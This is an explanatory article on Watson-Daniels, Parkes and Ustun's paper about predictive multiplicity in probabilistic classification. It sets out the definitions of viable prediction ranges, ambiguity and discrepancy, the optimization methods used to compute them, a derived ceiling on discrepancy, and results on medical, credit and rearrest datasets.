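# Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, AAAI 2023)

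## Why equally good models can disagree about a person's risk, and how the paper measures it

In statistics and machine learning, predictive multiplicity occurs when several models fit the same data about equally well but make conflicting predictions about the same people. It matters most when a prediction informs a decision about someone. For example, a bank sets loan terms by the estimated chance of default, a doctor weighs a drug against the estimated chance of a stroke, and a judge sees an estimated chance of rearrest. Developers usually keep the model with the best score and discard the rest. If a discarded model scored almost as well but would have given an applicant a very different risk estimate, then the applicant's estimate depends partly on which model the developer kept.

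*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* is an attempt to measure how often this happens when the prediction is a probability. Jamelle Watson-Daniels wrote it with David Parkes of Harvard and DeepMind and Berk Ustun of the University of California, San Diego. Watson-Daniels was then a doctoral student at Harvard and, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, is now a research scientist at Meta. The three posted a preprint in June 2022, presented the work at two workshops of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that year (one on fairness, causality and privacy, the other organized by Black in AI) and published it in the AAAI conference proceedings in June 2023. A revised version forms chapter 2 of Watson-Daniels's dissertation, *The Roads Not Taken* (2024), which Parkes and Ustun supervised.

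### From rival explanations to rival predictions

The underlying phenomenon is usually called the Rashomon Effect, a name the statistician Leo Breiman gave it in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), after the Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts about a crime but tell very different stories. Breiman's example is a regression for which an analyst wants the best five variables out of 30. There are about 140,000 ways to pick five, and many of the resulting equations will generally have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman wrote out three such equations, and only one variable appears in more than one of them, with a weight of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another. Breiman also found the effect in a small neural network, which reached 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error when trained 100 times from different random starting points.

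Breiman criticized the habit of fitting one model and treating it as an account of how nature works, as Rudin (2025) recounts in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. Rudin suggests that many models perform about equally well because outcomes are noisy. Unlike the presence of a chair in a photograph, default, illness and rearrest can differ between two people with identical records. When outcomes are this noisy, no method predicts very well. Analysts find that complicated models do poorly on new data, so they turn to simpler ones, a large fraction of which perform about the same. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers, add that finite samples also allow several interpretations of the same data.

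Breiman wrote about models whose explanations conflict. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, studied conflicting predictions in models that predict yes or no. Their baseline is the model with the fewest errors on the training data, and its competing models are all those of the same family whose error rate is at most a small tolerance higher. They measure disagreement with the baseline in two ways. Ambiguity is the share of people who get a different label from at least one competing model. Discrepancy is the largest share of labels that would change if a single competing model replaced the baseline.

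A toy example in the paper shows how much ambiguity and discrepancy can differ. It has 100 data points at the four corners of a square, 25 at each, with positive cases at two opposite corners and negative cases at the other two. No straight line separates the positive cases from the negative ones. Four linear classifiers tie for the best accuracy, each getting a different corner wrong, so all four qualify even with a tolerance of zero. Any two of them disagree on exactly two corners, so discrepancy is 50%. But at every corner at least one classifier contradicts the baseline, so ambiguity is 100%.

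One of the real datasets Marx and colleagues used contained records of 5,380 people, which the news organization ProPublica had compiled to examine COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. The researchers' baseline model was wrong about 32.7% of the training cases. When they allowed one more percentage point of error, a single competing model could change the prediction for 17% of people, and 44% of people had a prediction that at least one competing model would reverse. When they instead compared 1,100 ordinary logistic regressions trained with varying settings, these shares were only 7% and 10%. Because of this gap, the measures are defined over every model in the family, not just the ones someone happened to train.

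### What yes-or-no labels miss

The models in the 2023 paper are logistic regressions. A logistic regression multiplies each fact about a person by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the intercept), and passes the sum $s$ through the curve $1/(1+e^{-s})$, which turns any number into a probability. A sum of zero becomes 50%. Training looks for the weights with the lowest log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to what actually happened, averaged over everybody. A probability of 90% for something that happened gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 10% gives a loss of 2.30.

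AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Expected calibration error measures how far predicted risks are from observed frequencies. To compute it, we sort people into bins by predicted risk, find the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the share of people for whom the event occurred, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size.

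Suppose a logistic regression outputs only a label, "yes" for any risk above 50%. Doubling every weight, including the intercept, changes no labels because no one's weighted sum changes sign. It also leaves the ranking unchanged, but it lowers a 30% risk to about 16%. Ambiguity and discrepancy, as Marx and colleagues defined them, would both be zero between these two models.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues illustrate this with a constructed dataset of 200 positive and 200 negative cases and two models that agree on every label. The baseline has a log loss of 0.41, an AUC of 0.88 and a calibration error of 17%. The competing model is slightly worse on log loss, the score used for training, at 0.42, but slightly better on the other two, with an AUC of 0.89 and a calibration error of 16%. For one highlighted person, the baseline estimates a risk of 9.3% and the competitor estimates 40.0%.

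One person's estimate can change this much with little effect on the average loss because each person contributes only a small part of that average. Suppose the event never happens to this person. Raising the estimate from 9.3% to 40.0% then increases the loss for that one case by about 0.41. Spread over 400 people, that adds roughly 0.001 to the average loss, a tenth of the difference between the two models. (If the event does happen, the higher estimate improves the average.) Changing the weights also moves other people's estimates, so this calculation leaves out part of the change in loss, but it shows how little an average over a dataset constrains any one person's estimate.

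Probabilities also need their own measures because accuracy doesn't limit their disagreement in the way it does for yes-or-no predictions. Two yes-or-no models can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong, so accurate models can disagree about only a few people. Marx and colleagues used this fact to show that discrepancy is at most twice the baseline's error rate plus the tolerance. The four-corner example reaches this bound exactly, with 25% error and 50% discrepancy. The argument doesn't apply to risk estimates, since neither 10% nor 40% is simply wrong for a borrower who goes on to repay.

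### The definitions

Write $g_0$ for the baseline model, $g(x_i)$ for the risk estimate that a model $g$ gives to person $i$, $\mathcal{H}$ for the family of models, and $M$ for a performance score on which lower is better (log loss, calibration error, or 1 − AUC). The level set, which many authors call the Rashomon set, contains every model in the family that scores within an error tolerance $\epsilon$ of the baseline:

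$$\mathcal{H}_\epsilon(g_0) = \{\, g \in \mathcal{H} : M(g) \le M(g_0) + \epsilon \,\}$$

The paper adds the tolerance $\epsilon$ to the baseline model's loss, so with log loss, an $\epsilon$ of 1% allows up to 0.01 more loss than the baseline's, whatever the baseline's loss is. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) still adds a fixed tolerance, but its reference model can be any model with satisfactory performance, not necessarily the best one.

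For each person, the viable prediction range runs from the lowest to the highest risk estimate that competing models give:

$$V_\epsilon(x_i) = \Big[\, \min_{g \in \mathcal{H}_\epsilon(g_0)} g(x_i),\ \max_{g \in \mathcal{H}_\epsilon(g_0)} g(x_i) \,\Big]$$

Watson-Daniels and colleagues warn that some values within a viable prediction range may not come from any competing model. This cannot happen for logistic regression under log loss. The loss is convex, so any blend of two competing sets of weights also gives a competing model, and moving gradually from one set to the other produces every risk in between. There is no such guarantee with AUC or calibration error. The idea of such a range was not entirely new. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) credit the 2023 paper with extending the measures of Marx and colleagues to probabilities,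 but they also cite the "tethered hacking intervals" of Coker, Rudin and King (2021), which give the range of any statistic over the same set of models. When the statistic is a person's prediction, that interval is a viable prediction range.

The other two measures need a deviation threshold $\delta$. Let $\Delta_i(g)$ be the distance, up or down, between model $g$'s risk estimate for person $i$ and the baseline's. The two estimates conflict if that distance is at least $\delta$. In a sample of $n$ people, ambiguity is the share for whom some competing model produces a conflict:

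$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\Big\{\, i : \max_{g \in \mathcal{H}_\epsilon(g_0)} \Delta_i(g) \ge \delta \,\Big\}$$

Discrepancy is the largest share of people for whom one and the same competing model produces a conflict:

$$\text{discrepancy} = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{g \in \mathcal{H}_\epsilon(g_0)} \#\big\{\, i : \Delta_i(g) \ge \delta \,\big\}$$

The symbol # stands for the number of people who meet the condition in braces. The formulas differ only in where the maximum appears. Ambiguity has it inside the count, so it uses whichever competing model changes each person's estimate most. Discrepancy has it outside the count, so it uses the same competing model for everyone. Discrepancy can therefore never exceed ambiguity. A hospital can use discrepancy to find how many patients' estimates could shift if it swapped its model for another. It can use ambiguity to find the share of patients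 who would get no estimate if it withheld one from everyone whose number depends on the choice of model.

The user chooses both $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, and a figure for ambiguity means little without them. Raising $\epsilon$ admits more models, so neither measure can fall, while raising $\delta$ makes a conflict harder to reach, so neither can rise. The right $\epsilon$ depends on how precisely the baseline's true performance is known. A model that does slightly worse on the training data may do better in use, so Marx and colleagues recommend a tolerance wide enough that the level set probably includes the model that would do best in deployment. One way to find this tolerance is the bootstrap, which involves redrawing the sample at random many times and measuring how much the score varies. A tolerance smaller than that variation excludes models without good evidence against them.

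The right $\delta$ depends on the decision. Watson-Daniels and colleagues imagine a court that sorts defendants by their risk of failing to appear: low (0–10%), medium-low (10–20%), medium-high (20–30%) and high (30–100%). Here 10 points is an informative threshold, because an upward move of that size takes anyone in the three lower categories into a higher one. It does nothing to a defendant who goes from 90% to 80%. (The dissertation describes the same 10 points as enough to go from "low" to "high", which is wrong, as a person starting below 10% ends below 20%.)

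Their other example is stroke risk in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. One recommended scheme, easiest to read in the dissertation, is no blood thinner below 0.3%, perhaps one between 0.3% and 2.8%, and a prescription from 2.9% upward. A threshold of 10 points would miss nearly all the differences in risk that matter here, and Watson-Daniels suggests 1 point. But one fixed $\delta$ for everybody can only approximate a decision rule with unevenly spaced cut-offs. For example, moving from 2.0% to 3.0% changes the recommendation, while moving from 1.5% to 2.5% does not.

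The choice of the score $M$ also matters, because models that predict very different risks for the same person can have the same score. Suppose $M$ is 1 − AUC. AUC depends only on how the model ranks people, and raising the intercept of a logistic regression adds the same amount to everyone's sum, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Changing the intercept can therefore put any given person's risk at 1% or at 99% without changing the AUC. Applied literally, the definition gives every person a viable range under AUC that covers practically the whole scale, however small the tolerance. Calibration error has a similar problem, since a model that gives everyone the average risk has a calibration error of zero on the data but can't tell people apart. The AUC figures in the paper are less extreme only because the search behind them considers models that already have low log loss given some constraint.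 Ganesh and colleagues later proposed a definition under which models must perform alike on every score in a chosen list. Including log loss in the list limits both problems to what its tolerance allows.

### A worked example

In a simplified example with five people, the level set contains only the baseline and three competing models, A, B and C, and $\delta$ is 20 points.

| Person | Baseline | A | B | C | Viable range | Largest move from baseline |
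|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 12% | 9% | 35% | 9–35% | 25 points |
| 2 | 30% | 55% | 28% | 31% | 28–55% | 25 points |
| 3 | 50% | 48% | 75% | 52% | 48–75% | 25 points |
| 4 | 70% | 72% | 68% | 71% | 68–72% | 2 points |
| 5 | 90% | 90% | 88% | 91% | 88–91% | 2 points |

Competing model C changes person 1's risk estimate by 20 points or more, A does the same for person 2, and B for person 3, so ambiguity is three in five, or 60%. No single model changes more than one person's estimate that much, so discrepancy is 20%. Someone who replaced the baseline with any one of the three would see four of the five estimates hardly change, and would be mistaken to conclude that the choice of model affects only one person in five.

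Both measures also change in jumps as $\delta$ increases. At 2 points, ambiguity is 100% and discrepancy is 80%, since A and B each change four people's predicted risks by at least that much. Any threshold above 2 points and up to 25 gives 60% ambiguity and 20% discrepancy, and at 26 points both are zero. This is a good reason to report the measures over a range of thresholds, as Watson-Daniels and colleagues do.

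The yes-or-no measures give different results for the same five people. If a risk of 50% or more counts as "yes", model A changes the labels of person 2, who goes from 30% to 55%, and person 3, who goes from 50% to 48%. Models B and C change no labels, so ambiguity and discrepancy are both 40%. Person 3 counts because of a 2-point move, but the 25-point move under B changes no label, and person 1 does not count even though their risk more than triples under C.

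Whether a person counts as ambiguous depends on the distance from their baseline risk to the further end of their viable range, not on the width of the range alone. With $\delta$ at 20 points, a person with a baseline of 50% and a range of 31–69% is not ambiguous, because each end is only 19 points from the baseline, even though two competing models differ by 38 points about that person. With the same range and a baseline of 35%, the person would be ambiguous, because the upper end is 34 points away. The measures compare competing models with the deployed model, so disagreement among the competing models matters only to the extent that one of them differs from the deployed model.

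### How the range differs from other intervals

A viable prediction range shows how much a person's risk estimate varies among about equally good models in one family. Readers may take it for an error bar, but it isn't one in the usual sense, because it has no stated rate of containing the true value. Conformal prediction, a popular way of attaching intervals to machine-learning output, does have such a rate. It uses a model's past errors to build a set of outcomes for each new case that will include the true outcome at a chosen rate, say 90% of the time, provided that new cases resemble the old ones. For a yes-or-no event, that set concerns whether the person will default, not the person's risk. Person 4's viable range is a narrow 68–72%, which is evidence only that the choice of model within the family matters little. The person's true risk could still be 40% if every model in the family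 lacks some relevant fact.

Bayesian intervals are closer to viable ranges, because they also consider many models at once. A Bayesian analyst begins with a prior, which spreads probability over possible weights, and updates it on the data to get a posterior. *CREDO* (2026), a paper on prediction intervals, describes Bayesian predictive regions as the result of integrating uncertainty about the parameters through that posterior. A 90% credible interval for a patient's risk holds 90% of the posterior probability, so a model that fits well but lies in a region with very little of that probability barely affects the interval. A viable range runs from the lowest to the highest risk that any model within the tolerance assigns to the patient. Marx and colleagues thought that counting conflicts among models drawn from a posterior might understate multiplicity, because the draw wouldn't include every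 competing model. However, a viable range doesn't show which of the values inside it are more likely.

In the first version of the preprint, Watson-Daniels and colleagues compared the viable range with the credible interval for one patient. They used a small dataset on whether a breast biopsy is malignant, fitted a Bayesian logistic regression with a very spread-out prior, and drew 50,000 samples from the posterior. They set the tolerance from the highest loss within the 90% credible region and computed the patient's viable range, which was much wider than the credible interval.

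The wider range over the level set is unsurprising. With the tolerance set this way, the level set includes every model in the credible region, so its range must be at least as wide. The size of the gap is the only finding, and it comes from one patient, one dataset and one prior. A patient whose features are typical of the data might show a much smaller gap, and a tighter prior would change both the credible interval and the tolerance. The paper offers the comparison as a brief illustration of how two frameworks differ, and it can't support an estimate of how large that difference usually is.

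## How the competing models are found

A level set of logistic regressions contains infinitely many models, because a tiny change to any weight has almost no effect on the loss. They can't all be listed, but the measures depend only on the furthest any competing model can move one person's risk estimate and the most estimates a single competing model can move at once. Watson-Daniels and colleagues find the first by retraining the model many times under a constraint. They find the second with an integer program, an optimization problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers.

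### Retraining for one person at a time

Suppose the baseline puts a loan applicant's risk at 30%, and we want to know whether any competing model puts it at 50% or more. We can train the model with the lowest log loss among those that give this applicant a risk of at least 50%. If even that model's loss exceeds the baseline's by more than $\epsilon$, no competing model reaches 50%. Otherwise, the model we trained is a competing model that puts the risk at 50% or more.

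Watson-Daniels and colleagues call this a candidate model. For person $i$ and a target probability $p$, it is the solution to

$$\min_{w} L(w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \begin{cases} g(x_i) \ge p & \text{if } p > g_0(x_i) \\ g(x_i) \le p & \text{if } p < g_0(x_i) \end{cases}$$

where $w$ is the list of weights and $L$ the log loss. The logistic curve always rises, so a limit on the risk is also a limit on the weighted sum. For example, a risk of at least 50% means a sum of at least zero. The training problem therefore stays convex and gains only one linear constraint, and ordinary software can solve it to the global optimum. The solution gives the person exactly the target risk, because moving further from the baseline would only add loss.

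The researchers repeat this for every person and every target on a chosen grid. They work through the targets in increasing order and start each search from the previous solution. Below the baseline risk, a model that satisfies "at most 10%" also satisfies "at most 20%", so it is a valid starting point. Above the baseline risk, the previous solution falls just short of the new target but is usually close to the answer. Once they have the whole pool of candidates, they compute each one's score and keep those within $\epsilon$ of the baseline. (The formula for this step in the first preprint compares the baseline with itself, a slip that Watson-Daniels corrects in the dissertation.)

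The experiments use a grid of 11 targets: 1%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, then 99%. The largest sample has 8,768 people, so it needs up to 96,448 fits, though people with identical records can share them. The same pool of candidates can be used for every $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, since changing $\epsilon$ only changes which candidates pass. Each candidate that passes is used to assess everyone, so a model trained to move one applicant's estimate may reveal a conflict for another.

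### What the grid can miss

With log loss, this method computes ambiguity exactly if the targets for each person include their baseline risk plus $\delta$ and minus $\delta$. The candidate models for those two targets show whether any competing model changes the person's predicted risk by at least $\delta$. A fixed grid includes both targets only for some people. If $\delta$ is 20 points, a person with a baseline risk of 30% needs targets of 10% and 50%, which are on the grid, but a person at 37% needs 17% and 57%, which are not.

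For the person at 37%, the 20% and 50% targets are only 17 and 13 points away, so neither can produce a conflict. The nearest usable targets are 10% and 60% (27 and 23 points away). Suppose this person's true viable range is 18–58%. The person is ambiguous, because 58% is 21 points above the baseline. But the candidate for 60% exceeds the tolerance, and the candidates trained for this person give a range of only 20–50%. The search therefore misses the conflict unless a model trained for someone else gives this person a prediction far enough from 37%.

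The grid can understate ambiguity and the width of a viable range, but it can't overstate them. Near the baseline, the loss grows roughly with the square of the change in the weighted sum, so moving this person to 60% raises the loss by about a third more than moving them to 57%. The measured ambiguity therefore leaves out people whose predictions can reach the exact threshold within the allowed loss but can't reach the next grid target. The experiments could have used exact targets, since their four deviation thresholds (10, 20, 30 and 40 points) call for at most eight per person, fewer than the 11 on the grid.

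For AUC or calibration error, the method gives only a lower bound on ambiguity, however fine the grid. Each candidate has the lowest log loss for its target risk but not necessarily the best AUC, so if it fails the AUC limit, another model that gives the person the same risk may still pass. With AUC, such a model practically always exists, because shifting the intercept changes the predicted risks without changing the AUC. A complete search would therefore find an ambiguity of 100% for any $\delta$ below 50 points.

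In the dissertation, Watson-Daniels calls the candidate method "indirect" because the training doesn't require candidates to stay within the tolerance. For log loss, a direct search would also work. It would find the largest and smallest weighted sums that a person could receive from any model with a loss of at most $L(w_0)+\epsilon$, where $w_0$ is the baseline's weights. Both problems are convex, and their solutions give the exact ends of the viable range, but every new tolerance would require two new fits per person. A later chapter of the dissertation includes the performance limit in the search, but for linear regressions that rank people for a limited resource.

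### The program for discrepancy

Discrepancy doesn't split into separate problems for each person, because the same model has to produce all the conflicts. Each person's estimate can go up by $\delta$, go down by $\delta$ or do neither, so a sample of $n$ people has $3^n$ conceivable patterns. Watson-Daniels and colleagues search them with this program:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{w} \quad & \sum_i d_i \\
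\text{subject to} \quad & L(w) \le L(w_0) + \epsilon \\
& d_i = v_i + z_i \\
& M_{z,i}\,(1 - z_i) \ge s_i - U_i \\
& M_{v,i}\,(1 - v_i) \ge B_i - s_i \\
& d_i,\ v_i,\ z_i \in \{0,1\}
\end{aligned}
$$

The objective is the number of people with a conflicting estimate, and the first constraint keeps the model in the level set. For each person, the indicator $v_i$ is 1 if the estimate rises by at least $\delta$, and the indicator $z_i$ is 1 if it falls by at least $\delta$. They can't both be 1, so their sum $d_i$ counts the person at most once.

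The other two constraints link the indicators to the model. They use the person's weighted sum $s_i$ instead of the risk, because the sum is linear in the weights. The logit function, $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, turns a probability back into a weighted sum, so the thresholds are $U_i = \text{logit}(g_0(x_i) - \delta)$ on the low side and $B_i = \text{logit}(g_0(x_i) + \delta)$ on the high side.

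If $\delta$ is 20 points, a person with a baseline risk of 30% has a low threshold of logit(0.10) = −2.20 and a high threshold of logit(0.50) = 0. The person's baseline sum is logit(0.30) = −0.85, so a competing model's sum must be at least 1.35 lower or 0.85 higher to produce a conflict. For a person with a baseline risk of 10%, the low threshold would be a risk of −10%, which is impossible, so the program drops the indicator for that threshold.

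The constants $M$ let the indicators switch the constraints on and off, a standard technique called "Big-M". Suppose the allowed weights keep this person's sum between −10 and 10. Then $M_z$ is 10 + 2.20 = 12.20. If $z$ is 1, the left side of its constraint is zero, so the sum must be −2.20 or lower. If $z$ is 0, the constraint only requires the sum to be at most 10, which is always true. $M_v$ is 10, and setting $v$ to 1 requires a sum of at least 0. The constraints don't force an indicator to be 1 when the person crosses a threshold, but the solver sets it to 1 whenever it can because the program maximizes the count.

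Setting these constants requires the user to choose limits on the weights. Limits that are too tight exclude some competing models, and neither the preprint's appendix nor the dissertation gives the limits used. The printed formula for $M_z$ multiplies the largest allowed weight by the sum of the person's features, which gives the right maximum only if no feature is negative.

### Replacing the loss with tangents

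The remaining difficulty is that the solver needs linear constraints, but log loss is curved. This problem does not arise in Marx and colleagues' program for yes-or-no predictions, where the loss constraint limits a count of errors and every constraint is linear. Watson-Daniels and colleagues use outer approximation, which starts without the loss constraint and adds linear approximations of it as needed.

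The search itself is a method called branch and bound. The solver first lets the indicators take fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives an upper bound on the number of conflicts. It then fixes one indicator at 0 in one branch and at 1 in another, and continues dividing. It discards any branch whose upper bound is no better than the best model already found. Whenever it reaches a model $w^k$ whose indicators are all whole numbers, it computes the model's true log loss. If the loss is within the tolerance, it keeps the model. If not, it rejects the model and adds a cut:

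$$L(w^k) + \nabla L(w^k) \cdot (w - w^k) \le L(w_0) + \epsilon$$

Here $\nabla L(w^k)$ is the gradient, which holds the slope of the loss along each weight, so the left side is the tangent to the loss at the rejected model. A convex function never dips below its tangents. Any model whose true loss is within the tolerance therefore satisfies the cut too, and the cut can't remove a competing model. But it always removes $w^k$, where the tangent equals the true loss. (The sum printed in the appendix leaves out the intercept, probably a slip of notation, since the guarantee needs that term as well.)

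A model with only an intercept shows how quickly cuts can rule out a change in risk. If half the cases are positive, the baseline gives everyone a risk of 50% and has a log loss of 0.693, so an $\epsilon$ of 0.01 allows a loss of up to 0.703. If the solver first tries an intercept of 2, which gives everyone a risk of 88%, the loss is 1.127, and the resulting cut limits the intercept to 0.89, or a risk of 71%. Trying that limit next gives a loss of 0.788, and the second cut lowers the limit to 0.48, or 62%. A 20-point rise would need a risk of 70%, so two cuts have ruled it out for everyone. The highest risk within the tolerance is about 57%, but the solver can rule out the 20-point rise without finding that maximum.

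Ustun had used such cuts before, in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016, with Rudin), to fit scores with small whole-number weights. That method trained scores in minutes and proved that no better ones existed, and its training time grew linearly with the number of samples. That speed may not carry over to discrepancy, because the earlier problem has one whole-number weight per feature, whereas computing discrepancy takes up to two indicators per person, or 10,760 for the 5,380 people in the ProPublica data.

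### What a time limit does to "exact"

Watson-Daniels and colleagues describe the method as exact for discrepancy under log loss, which is true if the solver runs to completion. They used CPLEX, a commercial solver, on a single processor with 16 GB of memory. They set the permitted gap to zero and the time limit to 600 seconds, so the solver stops before the time limit only when its best model matches the upper bound on all models.

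Marx and colleagues explain that when a solver runs out of time, its best solution so far and its bound give a lower and an upper limit on discrepancy. They allowed six hours per dataset to compute discrepancy at all tolerances. Neither the 2023 paper nor the dissertation reports which runs finished within 600 seconds or gives the upper limits. Their discrepancy values are therefore certain only as lower bounds, although some or all may be exact.

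Runs may be slow. If the indicators can be fractions, then for the person at 30%, with sums between −10 and 10, the baseline's own sum of −0.85 allows $z$ to be as high as 0.89 and $v$ as high as 0.91. The solver can set both to 0.5 and count a full conflict even though the person's estimate hasn't changed. Its first upper bound may therefore be close to 100%, and lowering it can take far longer than finding a good model.

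For AUC and calibration error, the researchers reuse the models the solver finds as it runs. They keep those that satisfy the AUC or calibration limit and take the largest number of conflicts among them. This again gives a lower bound, even when the solver finishes.

### A ceiling on discrepancy

The paper gives no upper limit on discrepancy, but one can be derived from its definitions with a short calculation. The limit holds for logistic regression without regularization (a penalty on large weights), when discrepancy and loss are measured on the same training data.

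Write $p_i$ for the baseline's risk estimate for person $i$, $q_i$ for the competing model's, and $y_i$ for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. With a weighted sum of $s_i$, the person's log loss is $\ln(1+e^{s_i}) - y_i s_i$. At the baseline, the slope of the average loss is zero in every direction, which gives the first-order condition

$$\sum_i (y_i - p_i)\,x_i = 0$$

The competing model's weighted sums differ from the baseline's by $(w - w_0)\cdot x_i$. The condition therefore lets us replace each $y_i$ with $p_i$ when we subtract one model's total loss from the other's. What remains is

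$$L(w) - L(w_0) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[\, p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i} + (1-p_i)\ln\frac{1-p_i}{1-q_i} \right]$$

The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The extra loss of a competing model is thus exactly its average divergence from the baseline, and the actual outcomes no longer appear. Pinsker's inequality says that each divergence is at least $2(p_i - q_i)^2$. Everyone whose estimate moves by $\delta$ or more therefore uses up at least $2\delta^2$ of a total budget of $n\epsilon$, so

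$$\text{discrepancy} \le \frac{\epsilon}{2\delta^2}$$

At $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the ceiling is 12.5%. For the settings in the experiments, it is as follows.

| Deviation threshold | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 25% | 50% | none | none |
| 20 points | 6.3% | 12.5% | 25% | 62.5% |
| 30 points | 2.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 27.8% |
| 40 points | 1.6% | 3.1% | 6.3% | 15.6% |

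None of the 48 discrepancy values that Watson-Daniels reports for three datasets in the dissertation exceeds this ceiling. The ceiling also limits how far off a reported value can be if the solver ran out of time. For the mammogram data, the reported discrepancy is 3.6% at $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.2$, so the true value would still be between 3.6% and 12.5%.

This bound depends only on the two numbers the user chooses, whereas the yes-or-no bound of Marx and colleagues depends on the baseline's accuracy. No dataset can have a discrepancy above 12.5% at these settings, so a value below that is not in itself evidence that a dataset is stable. The bound is loosest for people with very high or low baseline risks. Moving someone's risk from 50% to 70% produces a divergence of 0.087, close to Pinsker's minimum of 0.08, while moving it from 5% to 25% produces a divergence of 0.144.

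Ambiguity has no such ceiling, because a different model can change each person's prediction, and each model can use the whole loss tolerance. Suppose a dataset consists of ten equal groups, half of each group's cases are positive, and the model has a separate weight for each group. The baseline predicts 50% for everyone. Raising one group's prediction to 70% increases the average loss by a tenth of 0.087, or 0.0087, which is within a tolerance of 0.01. Raising two groups' predictions increases it by 0.0174, which exceeds the tolerance. A single competing model can therefore change only one group's prediction by 20 points, so discrepancy is 10%. Ambiguity is 100%, because each group has a competing model that changes its prediction by that much.

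### Which models the method covers

The paper presents the method for logistic regression, but it also works for other linear models with a convex loss. Training may include a convex penalty on the weights, though this adds a term to the first-order condition, and the ceiling above no longer holds unchanged. The guarantees fail for models without a convex loss, such as neural networks. Retraining may stop at a solution that isn't the best one, so a candidate that misses the tolerance no longer proves that every other model would miss it too. A tangent may also lie above the true loss in places, so a cut could remove competing models. In a later chapter on neural networks, Watson-Daniels built the level set mainly from networks trained with different random seeds. Such a sample can reveal conflicts but can't rule out others.

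## What the experiments found, and how far the numbers reach

Watson-Daniels and colleagues ran their methods on small artificial datasets to see what causes predictive multiplicity, then on seven public datasets to see how common it is.

### What makes a dataset ambiguous

The artificial datasets are round clouds of random points, and every experiment on them uses an error tolerance of 5% and a deviation threshold of 20 percentage points. In the first experiment, which used 200 data points, ambiguity rose from 1% to 21% when the researchers widened the clouds so that the two classes overlapped more. The ambiguous points were mostly outliers and points near the boundary between the classes.

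The second experiment has 320 points, including two clusters of outliers. Ambiguity was 1% with the outliers far from the boundary and 3% with the outliers close to it. That is a difference of about six of the 320 points in one random dataset, so it is weak evidence on its own, but the shape of the logistic curve gives a reason to expect it. Adding 0.85 to the weighted sum raises a 50% risk to 70%, while lowering a 99% risk by the same 20 percentage points requires subtracting 3.27.

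In the third experiment, the data contain two groups whose features relate to the outcome differently, so a model that fits one group well fits the other poorly. When the majority was ten times the size of the minority, overall ambiguity was 7%, and it mostly affected the minority. When the groups were equal in size, so that neither was a minority, overall ambiguity was much higher, at 53%.

Both results follow from how the groups share the loss tolerance. A competing model's extra loss is its average divergence from the baseline, and moving someone from 50% to 70% uses 0.087. At 10:1 the minority is 9% of the sample, so a model that changes only the minority's estimates can spend 0.05/0.09, or about 0.55, on each member. That is plenty. A model that changes only the majority's estimates can spend 0.055 on each, which is too little to move all of them by 20 points. Most of the ambiguous people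 are therefore in the minority, but the minority is so small that overall ambiguity stays low. At 1:1 a model can spend 0.10 per person on either group, so both groups are exposed. (This is idealized, since changing the weights usually affects both groups at once and many people start far from 50%.)

### The seven datasets

| Dataset | Outcome | People | Features | Positive cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
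| Mammography | breast cancer | 961 | 12 | 46% | 0.85 |
| Sleep apnea | diagnosis of obstructive sleep apnea | 1,537 | 36 | 41% | 0.76 |
| Rearrest | rearrest for any crime | 5,380 | 18 | 46% | 0.72 |
| Violent rearrest | rearrest for a violent crime | 8,768 | 18 | 12% | 0.67 |
| Credit | default on a loan | 30,000 | 23 | 78% | 0.74 |
| Bank marketing | opening an account after a sales call | 41,188 | 57 | 11% | 0.82 |
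| Census income | earning over $50,000 in 1994 | 32,561 | 36 | 24% | 0.90 |

The researchers used random samples of 5,000 people from each of the last three datasets. The 78% for credit follows from the class ratio they report. It is probably the share of customers who repaid, because few lenders could survive a 78% default rate. Both rearrest datasets come from records that ProPublica compiled. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), these records cover defendants from Broward County, Florida, who were arrested in 2013 or 2014 and assessed with COMPAS.

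Watson-Daniels and colleagues describe all seven datasets as risk assessment tasks in high-stakes domains. That description fits the medical, credit and rearrest data better than the other two. A wrong guess about who will open a bank account after a sales call, for example, does little harm.

### How many estimates can move

Every person in every dataset had a viable prediction range wider than zero. This was inevitable, because a slight change to the intercept moves everyone's estimate a little and barely increases the loss. The size of the movement is more informative. The heat maps in Watson-Daniels's dissertation show ambiguity and discrepancy for three datasets at every combination of four tolerances and four thresholds. The values at a threshold of 20 points are as follows.

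| Dataset | Measure | ε = 0.5% | ε = 1% | ε = 2% | ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | ambiguity | 10.5% | 35.3% | 77.1% | 100% |
| | discrepancy | 1.7% | 3.6% | 12.6% | 36.3% |
| Sleep apnea | ambiguity | 78.4% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 100% |
| | discrepancy | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.6% | 20.9% |
| Rearrest | ambiguity | 16.3% | 51.4% | 100% | 100% |
| | discrepancy | 2.5% | 5.4% | 11.4% | 25.9% |

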